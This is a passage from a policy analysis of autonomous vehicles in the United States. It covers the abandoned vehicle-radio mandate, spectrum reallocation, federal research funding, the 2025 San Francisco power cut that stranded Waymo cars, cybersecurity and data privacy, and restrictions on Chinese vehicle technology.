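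This works only if both cars have the radio. If equipped cars are spread randomly through traffic, the chance that a car and the one ahead both have it is the square of their share of traffic. If 10% of cars are equipped, the chance is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. *Preparing a Nation for Autonomous Vehicles* cites estimates by Steven Shladover and colleagues of how much capacity a lane would gain. The table applies them to a freeway lane that carries 2,000 vehicles an hour.

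| Share of cars with cooperative cruise control | Chance that a car and the one ahead both have it | Added lane capacity | Vehicles an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | About 1% | 2,020 |
| 50% | 25% | About 21% | 2,420 |
| 90% | 81% | About 80% | 3,600 |

The second and third columns measure different things, so their close match is partly coincidence. But the squared share explains why the first few million equipped cars would add almost no capacity and later ones would add a lot.

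Automated cars can reduce some congestion without vehicle radio. FHWA attributed a quarter of congestion to incidents on the road, about half of them crashes, so preventing every crash would remove roughly an eighth of congestion. Automated cars can also smooth traffic by braking and accelerating more gently. Fagnant and Kockelman cited research in which smoother driving raised speeds in congested freeway traffic by 8% to 13%, depending partly on whether the cars exchanged messages. They expected most of the early reduction in freeway delays to come from smoother flow and fewer bottlenecks, and little from added capacity.

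The most ambitious idea was to replace traffic lights with a system that assigns each approaching car a time to cross. Such a system might nearly eliminate waiting at intersections, but one study suggested that it would require at least 95% of vehicles to be automated.

Extra capacity would also attract more traffic. In the research Fagnant and Kockelman reviewed, a 1% increase in an area's freeway lanes led on average to about 0.74% more driving in the long run. They calculated that if the response were only half as large, driving would still increase by 26% once automated vehicles made up 90% of the market. Drivers would still benefit from being able to make more trips, but delays would fall by less than one would expect from the capacity figures.

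### The proposed radio mandate

Few buyers will pay for a vehicle radio if no other cars have one. To solve this problem, NHTSA proposed in January 2017, in the last days of the Obama administration, to require a radio in every new car and light truck. Each vehicle would broadcast its position, speed, direction and braking up to ten times a second, over a few hundred yards. A car could then warn its driver about another vehicle approaching from behind a building, where cameras and radar can't detect it.

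NHTSA expected the radio equipment to cost between about $135 and $300 per vehicle, and to save roughly 1,000 lives or more a year once most vehicles had it. The requirement would have begun two model years after the final rule and taken three more years to cover all new vehicles. After another ten years, with 16 million equipped vehicles sold each year, 57% of the roughly 280 million vehicles on American roads would have a radio, and both vehicles would have one in only about a third of encounters.

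The proposal was mainly for human drivers. It would also have let automated vehicles detect hidden traffic and follow each other closely, but robotaxis could be built without it.

Some of the people GAO interviewed objected that other wireless technologies were already available, and that mandating one could cause problems if a better one emerged. NHTSA had designed its proposal around a short-range radio similar to Wi-Fi, although it would have allowed other technologies that could exchange messages with it. Supporters of a rival technology based on mobile phone networks wanted carmakers to be free to choose.

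The Trump administration did not finish the rule. In its 2018 policy, *Preparing for the Future of Transportation*, the U.S. Department of Transportation promised regulations "as nonprescriptive and performance-based as possible", which fits poorly with requiring a particular kind of equipment. Toyota had planned to put the short-range radio in its American cars starting in 2021 but suspended the plan in 2019, citing a lack of commitment from other carmakers and doubts about whether the government would preserve the radio band.

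NHTSA formally withdrew the proposal in November 2023, under President Biden. By then another federal agency had reassigned most of the frequencies to other uses, and NHTSA wanted more evidence on how the newer radio technology performed.

### Why vehicles lost most of their radio band

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) decides who may use which radio frequencies. In 1999 it reserved 75 megahertz for vehicle safety messages. In November 2020 it voted unanimously to open 45 megahertz, or 60% of the band, to Wi-Fi and other unlicensed uses. It kept the remaining 30 megahertz for vehicles but required vehicle radios to switch to the technology based on mobile phone networks.

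The FCC acted mainly because hardly anyone had used the band for vehicles in two decades, while demand for Wi-Fi had grown quickly. The 45 megahertz lay next to frequencies that Wi-Fi already used, so home routers could combine the two into a wider and faster channel. The FCC thought 30 megahertz would be enough for basic safety messages.

DOT, state transportation officials and many carmakers disagreed. They feared interference from nearby Wi-Fi and wanted room for larger messages, such as one car's sensor data about a pedestrian another car couldn't see. A federal appeals court upheld the FCC's decision in 2022.

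The FCC was right that the band had gone largely unused, but the government was partly responsible. Carmakers had little reason to install radios without a mandate, and NHTSA had spent years deciding whether to issue one. Each year of delay made it harder to justify keeping the frequencies empty.

State officials had told GAO in 2017 that they feared early investments might go into the wrong technology, and the decision confirmed that fear. States that had installed the older radios beside their roads had to replace them or shut them down. In 2024 the FCC issued final rules for the newer radios and gave users of the older ones about two years to stop.

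The U.S. Department of Transportation tried again in August 2024 with a national plan, *Saving Lives with Connectivity*. The department wanted connected-vehicle radio along 20% of the country's main highways and at a quarter of the traffic signals in the 75 largest metropolitan areas by 2028. The plan relied on grants and cooperation to reach these "aspirational goals," as the department called them, and did not require anyone to install the radios.

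The loss of the mandate probably left human drivers less safe than they would have been and postponed the large gains in lane capacity. There is little sign that it delayed automated vehicles. Waymo, Tesla and Zoox all started services using onboard sensors, and DOT states in its 2026 strategy that deployment requires neither vehicle radio nor other smart infrastructure.

### What Washington offered and what it paid for

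In January 2016, Transportation Secretary Anthony Foxx announced that President Obama would ask Congress for nearly $4 billion over ten years for trials of connected and automated vehicles in selected corridors across the country. The request was part of a larger transportation plan that depended on a new fee of about $10 per barrel of oil. The Republican Congress rejected the fee and never funded the program.

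Congress and DOT instead supported the field through a series of smaller programs.

| Program | Amount | What it paid for |
|---|---|---|
| Technology grants under the 2015 highway law | $60 million a year for five years | Many kinds of traffic technology, with automated vehicles eligible |
| Smart City Challenge, 2016 | $40 million | A package of projects in Columbus, Ohio |
| Automated vehicle research, 2018 | $100 million | Research, including about $60 million for demonstrations |
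| SMART grants under the 2021 infrastructure law | $100 million a year for five years | Many kinds of transportation technology |
| Vehicle radio grants, 2024 | About $60 million | Projects in Arizona, Texas and Utah |
| Rural automated vehicle research, 2026 | $25 million | Studies of deployment outside cities |
| Digital corridors, 2026 | $20 million | Sharing highway data between states |

Excluding the 2015 technology grants and the SMART grants, which also funded many other things, these programs total about $245 million, or 6% of what Obama proposed. The federal government spent more than this, because DOT also has a regular research budget.

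The benefits of a demonstration can be uncertain, as in Columbus, whose Smart City program included a slow automated shuttle for a neighborhood with poor transit. The shuttle began carrying passengers in February 2020, with an attendant aboard. It stopped carrying them within weeks, after a sudden halt threw a woman from her seat, and later delivered boxes of food. The city learned something about the technology's limits, but the shuttle did not lead to a lasting passenger service.

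DOT awarded the 2018 program's demonstration money to eight projects in seven states, including automated driving on rural roads in Iowa and Texas and in work zones in Pennsylvania. These were sensible subjects for public money because companies were concentrating on cities with plenty of customers. GAO noted that about half of traffic deaths happen in rural areas, yet the robotaxi services all began in cities and suburbs.

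### Whether the technology needed public research money

Fagnant and Kockelman called a strong federal role in funding research "essential". Private companies spent far more than the federal government on developing the vehicles. General Motors alone put more than $10 billion into Cruise, while Obama had wanted to spend $4 billion on the whole field over a decade. Waymo built the largest service with money from Alphabet and outside investors. If Congress had approved the $4 billion, much of it would have gone to radios and roadside equipment that Waymo's cars did not need.

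Public money had mattered more at the start. In 2004, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) held a race for driverless vehicles over about 150 miles of desert. The best vehicle travelled just over seven miles. Five vehicles finished a similar course the next year, and six completed a 2007 contest that required them to obey traffic rules and avoid other vehicles. Sebastian Thrun, who led the winning team in 2005, went on to start Google's self-driving project. Chris Urmson, who later ran that project, had helped lead the 2007 winning team. The prizes cost a few million dollars, though the teams also relied on universities and sponsors. By 2013, companies were willing to pay for the next stage of development.

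However, Fagnant and Kockelman wanted the money for research into the vehicles' wider effects, which companies have less reason to study and little reason to publish. The evidence supports them better on this point. The best data on how far robotaxis drive empty comes from reports that California requires, and no comparable national source exists. A city planning roads for 2045 still has to guess whether robotaxis will reduce or increase traffic.

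More federal money would not have guaranteed better research, because researchers can't measure the effects of a large fleet that doesn't exist, or of an existing one if its operator keeps the trip data confidential. Requiring operators to report mileage and trips might now be more useful than another round of demonstration grants.

The federal government also funds research into how automated vehicles could cooperate with each other and with traffic signals. *Research Areas*, from DOT's transportation technology office (the ITS JPO), describes the aim as getting more from existing roads and spending less on new ones. The benefits would go to everyone on the road, so no single company has much reason to pay for this work, which makes the case for public money stronger here than for developing robotaxis.

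### The plan for interstate corridors

DOT's 2026 strategy again includes corridors, but gives roadside equipment a much smaller role than Obama's proposal did. The department wants states to publish highway data in a common form, so that trucks can keep using it when they cross state lines. Lockridge lists emergency closures, work zones and temporary lane shifts among the possible uses. DOT is also working to make traffic rules readable by computers, which would help companies keep up with differences between states.

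In November 2026, DOT put $20 million into the first grants, according to FleetOwner's *DOT directs $20 million to launch Great American Digital Corridors program* (2026). The grants can cover a project's full cost, so states need no matching funds. Spread over the nearly 49,000 miles of the Interstate system, the money would come to about $400 a mile. That might pay for connecting databases that states already have, but not for much new equipment.

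This kind of data could help self-driving cars handle freeway lane closures, a known weakness. If Waymo's cars had received an accurate notice of each closed lane, they could have changed lanes or left the freeway before reaching the cones. But a crew may set up late, move its cones during the night or forget to update the notice, so the car still needs to recognize a closure by itself.

Sharing data instead of installing equipment also protects states from another bad investment. Fischer reports that DOT does not expect road owners to make special investments for automated vehicles in the foreseeable future. A shared data format helps navigation apps and human drivers even if driverless trucks remain rare, and states can revise it without replacing roadside radios.

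### The San Francisco power cut

Robotaxis can use ordinary roads without special equipment, but a power cut in San Francisco showed that they can still depend on infrastructure in ways their makers underestimate. On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers, roughly a third of the city. Traffic signals went dark across several neighborhoods. Many Waymo cars stopped in the street or at intersections, some blocking traffic, and Waymo suspended its service that evening.

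California drivers must treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. Waymo said afterward that its cars follow the same rule and had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a car sometimes sent a request for remote staff to confirm that it was safe to proceed. So many requests arrived at once that the staff fell behind, and cars waited in the road for answers.

In the third quarter of 2026, Waymo's remote staff helped its California vehicles an average of about 73 times an hour. If one in ten of the 7,000 crossings had prompted a request, the staff would have received 700 requests, as many as the whole California fleet normally generates in nearly ten hours. Most would have come within a few hours from one part of one city. Waymo has not published the actual number of requests.

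It is sensible for a car to ask remote staff for help at a broken signal, but this becomes a hazard when hundreds of cars need help at once, because they share the same staff and a stopped car can block the one behind it. Human drivers also slow down at dark signals, and the power cut would have caused jams without Waymo, but each driver can decide when to go without waiting for a reply.

Traffic signals that send data by radio would not have solved the problem by themselves, because they can't transmit without power. Backup batteries would keep the lights working for everyone, at least for a few hours. Waymo said it would give its cars information about regional power outages so that they could cross dark intersections more decisively, and would improve its emergency procedures.

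The failure also had political consequences. Although San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, had promoted Waymo's growth as good for the city's economy and image, he publicly backed Representative Kevin Mullin's bill on emergency response in July 2026, DiFeliciantonio reported.

Mullin's proposed 30-second limit for answering an emergency hotline would be a useful test of whether a company has enough staff on an ordinary day. Regulators should also ask for evidence from a simulated power cut or earthquake, in which many vehicles need help at once and the mobile network may be overloaded.

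## Cybersecurity and the data vehicles collect

In the mid-2010s, policy analysts feared that someone would deliberately make self-driving vehicles crash, or stop many of them at once, as the San Francisco power cut later did by accident. They also feared that companies and governments would use the vehicles to track the people inside them.

### An attack on many vehicles at once

In *Preparing a Nation for Autonomous Vehicles*, Fagnant and Kockelman listed hackers, disgruntled employees, terrorists and hostile nations as possible attackers. Their worst case was a virus that makes the whole national fleet swerve at once. They doubted that anyone could make the system completely secure, since each vehicle offers a way into it.

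They still thought such an attack would be hard to mount. Stealing information is easier than sabotage, and a security executive they consulted said most attacks at the time were espionage. Disrupting a car's sensors or communications takes more skill, taking over its controls is harder still, and taking over a whole fleet at once is probably hardest. Engineers can also separate the computers that drive the car from those that communicate, so that breaking into one set does not give control of the other.

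In July 2015, two security researchers, Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek, showed that this separation could fail. They used the mobile phone network to break into the entertainment system of a Jeep on a highway near St. Louis, and from there cut power to its wheels. The driver was a reporter who had agreed to the test. Fiat Chrysler then recalled 1.4 million vehicles. The Jeep was an ordinary car, so the danger did not depend on automation, but its driver could still steer to the side of the road.

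The virus Fagnant and Kockelman imagined might have spread from car to car by radio. Most cars never got the necessary radios, but robotaxi companies now send new software to all their vehicles from a central system. An attacker who took over that system would not need a self-spreading virus. But a company with one system to protect can hire specialists and suspend its service within minutes, while private owners may ignore a warning for months.

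An attacker could do serious harm without crashing the cars. Stopping several hundred of them at intersections could block ambulances across a city, as the power cut showed. There is no well-documented case of hackers taking control of a robotaxi in service, but people have disrupted the cars by simpler means. In 2023, protesters in San Francisco disabled robotaxis by putting traffic cones on their hoods, and in 2025 pranksters there ordered about 50 Waymos to the same dead-end street.

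### Voluntary security standards

NHTSA published voluntary best practices in 2016 and revised them in 2022, but it did not set the early security standards that Fagnant and Kockelman wanted. The practices include building several layers of protection, watching for intrusions and planning how to respond. Carmakers had already set up the Automotive Information Sharing and Analysis Center in 2015 to warn each other about threats. These warnings are useful because many carmakers buy parts from the same suppliers, but they do not oblige a company to fix anything.

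The cybersecurity plans proposed in the 2017 House bill never became a legal requirement. NHTSA can still order a recall if a security flaw makes a vehicle dangerous, but that power works best after someone has found the flaw. In the European Union, a carmaker must show an approval authority how it manages cybersecurity before it can sell a new type of car. California came closer to the European approach in 2018, when it required companies to certify that their driverless cars could detect and respond to cyberattacks.

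### Who controls the data

Fagnant and Kockelman asked five questions about the data that self-driving vehicles would collect. The law has answered them only in part.

| Question in 2013 | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Who should own or control the data? | Under a 2015 federal law, crash recorder data belongs to the vehicle's owner, which for a robotaxi is usually a company |
| What types of data will companies store? | No general federal limit |
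| With whom will they share it? | Police and regulators in some cases, and others as company policy and state law allow |
| How will they make it available? | NHTSA publishes crash reports, but companies keep most trip details and video confidential |
| For what purposes may anyone use it? | Mostly a matter of company policy and state privacy laws |

Fagnant and Kockelman wanted some of this data to be shared. Traffic engineers could use it to time signals, planners to choose better projects, and governments to charge drivers by the mile instead of taxing gasoline. Advertisers might pay enough for it to make the vehicles cheaper. But the same records would let an official track a particular person, so the researchers wanted federal limits on sharing them. They warned that if the government did nothing, people would probably have little or no protection.

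Congress has not passed a general privacy law. About 20 states have their own, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can act against companies that deceive people. In January 2025, the FTC accused General Motors of recording drivers' locations as often as every three seconds and selling data about their driving without proper consent. Analysts had feared this kind of misuse from self-driving vehicles, but it appeared first in cars that people drove themselves. General Motors agreed that for five years it would not give location and driving data to consumer reporting agencies, which supply insurers.

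### Police requests for robotaxi video

A robotaxi also records people who never chose to ride in it. Waymo's cars have as many as 29 cameras to see the road around them, according to Michigan Public's *Waymo called the cops on teen riders, raising privacy concerns* (2026), and other cameras and microphones monitor the cabin.

Police use video from self-driving cars in investigations. A San Francisco police training document described the cars as a possible source of such video, according to IAPP's *San Francisco police obtain autonomous vehicle video footage*. By 2023, police in San Francisco and in Maricopa County, Arizona, had obtained search warrants for Waymo's video, 404 Media reported. Los Angeles police later published a Waymo clip of a hit-and-run on YouTube to ask for the public's help in identifying the driver. In 2026, a burglar took a Waymo to a San Francisco yoga studio, stole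 clothes and left in the same car. EVwire's report on the theft noted that police routinely obtain video from Waymos and Teslas.

Nobody outside the company can tell how often this happens. Google received nearly 290,000 government requests for user information in the first half of 2025 and disclosed some information in response to more than 80% of them, but these figures cover all its services worldwide.

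According to EconoTimes' *Waymo Says It Considers Footage Requests Through Formal Legal Process* (2026), Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, said in November 2026 that the company considers only formal legal requests for footage, such as search warrants and court orders, and checks the scope of each one. An earlier article, Techdirt's *Waymo Tells Cops*, praised this policy but still called the average Waymo "a surveillance conveyance". Its headline described the policy as "Get A Warrant", which slightly overstates the protection, because police can obtain some court orders with less evidence than a warrant requires.

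Thierer and Hagemann wanted the law to require a warrant. A company's policy protects people less, since the company can change it and its competitors need not follow it. According to Gizmodo, it is also unsettled how the Fourth Amendment, which limits government searches, applies to robotaxi video.

A warrant requirement would not have affected a July 2026 case in San Mateo, California, because Waymo called the police itself. Its systems had detected two 15-year-old passengers who, according to the police, were drinking and firing toy guns from the car. Waymo disabled the car, and officers responding to a report of a firearm made what they called a high-risk traffic stop. They released the teenagers to their parents and said any charges would depend on the video from inside the car.

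Bruce Schneier, a security expert at the University of Toronto, compared such monitoring to a taxi driver glancing in the mirror. A driver who thought a passenger was shooting from the window would certainly call the police, but a driver does not keep a recording of every passenger. Alessandro Acquisti, who studies privacy at MIT, doubted that riders fully know how the company will use what it records.

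### The rule on Chinese and Russian technology

Worries about hacking and tracking eventually led the Commerce Department to issue a binding rule in January 2025, but it applies only to technology from China and Russia. Both countries can compel companies to cooperate with their intelligence services, according to *Connected Vehicles*, a summary by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that enforces the rule. A Chinese supplier might therefore have to give its government data about Americans or access to their cars.

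The rule has three main parts:

1. From model year 2027, companies controlled from China or Russia may not sell connected vehicles in the United States that contain the technology the rule covers, or offer commercial services there with automated ones.
2. From the same model year, no manufacturer may import or sell a vehicle that uses Chinese or Russian software for automated driving or for communicating with the outside world.
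3. From model year 2030, nobody may import Chinese or Russian communication hardware for these vehicles.

The rule does not cover vehicles already on the road or those over 10,000 pounds, so it leaves out heavy trucks. It also does not treat cameras, radar or laser sensors as communication hardware, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *ICTS Supply Chain* (2025), so a robotaxi could still carry a Chinese laser sensor. Excluding sensors is reasonable if the aim is to control the parts that send data out or let commands in, because a sensor with no connection of its own cannot send data out of the vehicle.

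The rule closed the American market to some of Waymo's most experienced competitors. In 2024, the Chinese companies Pony.ai, AutoX and Baidu's Apollo were testing on American roads, according to Fortune (2024). They can no longer plan a commercial service with new vehicles in the United States without special permission, even if they buy American software. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *General Authorization No. 1 (Amended)* (2026) allows manufacturers to test vehicles containing banned technology on public roads for fewer than 30 days a year, but it excludes companies under Chinese control.

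The rule does nothing about an attack on American software, or about what an American company does with its own recordings.

### Waymo's Chinese-built vans

Waymo's new Ojai van comes from Zeekr, a brand of the Chinese carmaker Geely. The vans arrive without self-driving or communication systems, and Waymo fits its own at a plant in Mesa, Arizona, according to 凤凰网's *关税高达127.5%也划算！谷歌Waymo自动驾驶公司已买3200辆中国汽车* (2026). The Commerce Department's rule counts fitting a driving system as part of manufacturing, so Waymo rather than Zeekr appears to be the maker of the finished vehicle. The rule's exemptions depend on the model year, as the Code of Federal Regulations' *Exemptions* shows, so the article is wrong to say that the rule exempts contracts signed before 2030.

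Fix (2026), in *Washington blocked Polestar. So why are Chinese-built robotaxis on American streets?*, asks who is checking Waymo's assurance that its American technology makes the vans secure. Mostly, the company itself is. Where the rule requires a declaration, the manufacturer certifies that it has looked into its suppliers and found no banned software. The Commerce Department can demand the evidence, but the rule does not require an independent inspection. As with self-certification under NHTSA's safety standards, officials may learn of a problem only after the vehicles are in use.

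Waymo had imported more than 3,200 of the vans by August 2026, over 2,600 of them that year, according to Carscoops' *Google's Waymo Is Paying 127.5% Tariffs To Fill Its Robotaxi Fleet* (2026). Each has a declared value of about $38,000. A 127.5% tariff raises that to about $86,500, and $25,000 of Waymo equipment brings the total to about $111,500. AutoTechInsight's *Waymo imports more than 3,200 Zeekr-built Ojai robo-taxis* gives a lower rate of 102.5%, which would make the total about $102,000. Either way, the van costs far less than the Jaguars in Waymo's older fleet, which cost an estimated $200,000 or more each.

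### The 2026 bill

Congress may go further and ban the vehicles themselves. On July 22, 2026, the Senate Commerce Committee passed the Connected Vehicle Security Act, from Senators Bernie Moreno (R-Ohio) and Elissa Slotkin (D-Michigan), by voice vote. The committee's version would ban importing, selling or operating vehicles made by companies from China and certain other countries, according to Roll Call's *Bill to ban certain Chinese cars approved by Senate panel* (2026). Moreno called today's cars "roving electronic devices" and warned that a foreign government could take over their steering and brakes.

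Ted Cruz, the committee's chairman, supported the bill but thought parts of it were too broad. The bill would bar any company with more than 15% Chinese ownership, and Chinese investors hold nearly 20% of Mercedes-Benz, which builds cars in Alabama. Moreno replied that companies could seek waivers and that the ownership limit would not apply until 2030. Cruz also said the bill's broad definition of connected hardware could add about $5,000 to the price of a car by restricting foreign batteries. The committee voted 19–9 against narrowing that definition.

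In early December, House and Senate sponsors announced an agreement on the bill, set out in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar, Dingell Lead Bipartisan, Bicameral Agreement to Ban Chinese Vehicles* (2026). Stumpf's *America Is Getting Closer To Banning Chinese Cars Until At Least 2042* reports that the House plans to vote the following week and would need a two-thirds majority to pass it. The bans on vehicles and software would begin in 2027 and those on hardware in 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Teamsters Endorse Connected-Vehicle Security Bill With House Review Possible* (2026). IANS's *US lawmakers agree on China vehicle curbs* (2026) lists autoworkers' and steelworkers' unions among the bill's supporters, who also want to protect American jobs.

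If the final law covers every vehicle that a Chinese company builds, Waymo could lose its supply of new vans within weeks. The imports could probably continue if the law covers only software and communication systems, as the current rule does. The committee's ban on operating such vehicles would be worse for Waymo, because without an exception or a waiver, the ban could also force vans already in the fleet off the road.

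Waymo could still grow without Zeekr. Imports of Zeekr vans have averaged about 300 a month, and at that rate roughly 3,900 more would arrive by the end of 2027. Waymo needs more than 15,000 additional vehicles to reach its target of 20,000 by then, so it must buy most of them elsewhere even without a ban. In 2024 it agreed to use Hyundai cars built in Georgia. A ban would probably raise Waymo's costs and delay its launch in some cities rather than stop the company.

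### Whether these concerns slowed deployment

Fear of hacking has had little visible effect on deployment. Waymo, Tesla and Zoox all started services without a federal cybersecurity standard. The lack of a known attack is only weak evidence that the vehicles are secure, because a capable attacker might wait until the fleets are larger.

Privacy worries have hurt Waymo more, but still only a little. During protests against immigration raids in Los Angeles in 2025, people vandalized its cars, apparently because they thought police could use video from them, and Waymo temporarily suspended service there. In a Pew Research Center survey published in July 2026, 71% of Americans said they would feel uncomfortable in a driverless car, but that figure does not show how many were worried about privacy rather than safety.

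The Commerce Department's rule has restricted deployment more than fears about cybersecurity or data collection did. It keeps out companies that already run robotaxis in China and might have offered Americans more choice and lower fares. Whether the added security justifies excluding them depends on how likely China is to misuse the cars, which the public has little evidence to judge.

Privacy advocates reply that rapid growth does not show people have accepted the monitoring. Only 5% of Americans in the Pew survey had ever ridden in a driverless car, and pedestrians have no way to refuse being filmed by one. Irina Raicu, who directs the internet ethics program at Santa Clara University, pointed out that a car with nobody else in it feels private, so passengers may forget that it is recording them. Acquisti said a driverless service does not have to monitor its passengers, because engineers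 could build in technology that protects passenger privacy.

The advocates are right that deployment is a poor test of rules on vehicle data. Although a robotaxi needs cameras to drive, it can operate without keeping the footage for long after an uneventful trip. Congress could limit how long companies keep video and require police to get a warrant for it without taking any cars off the road.
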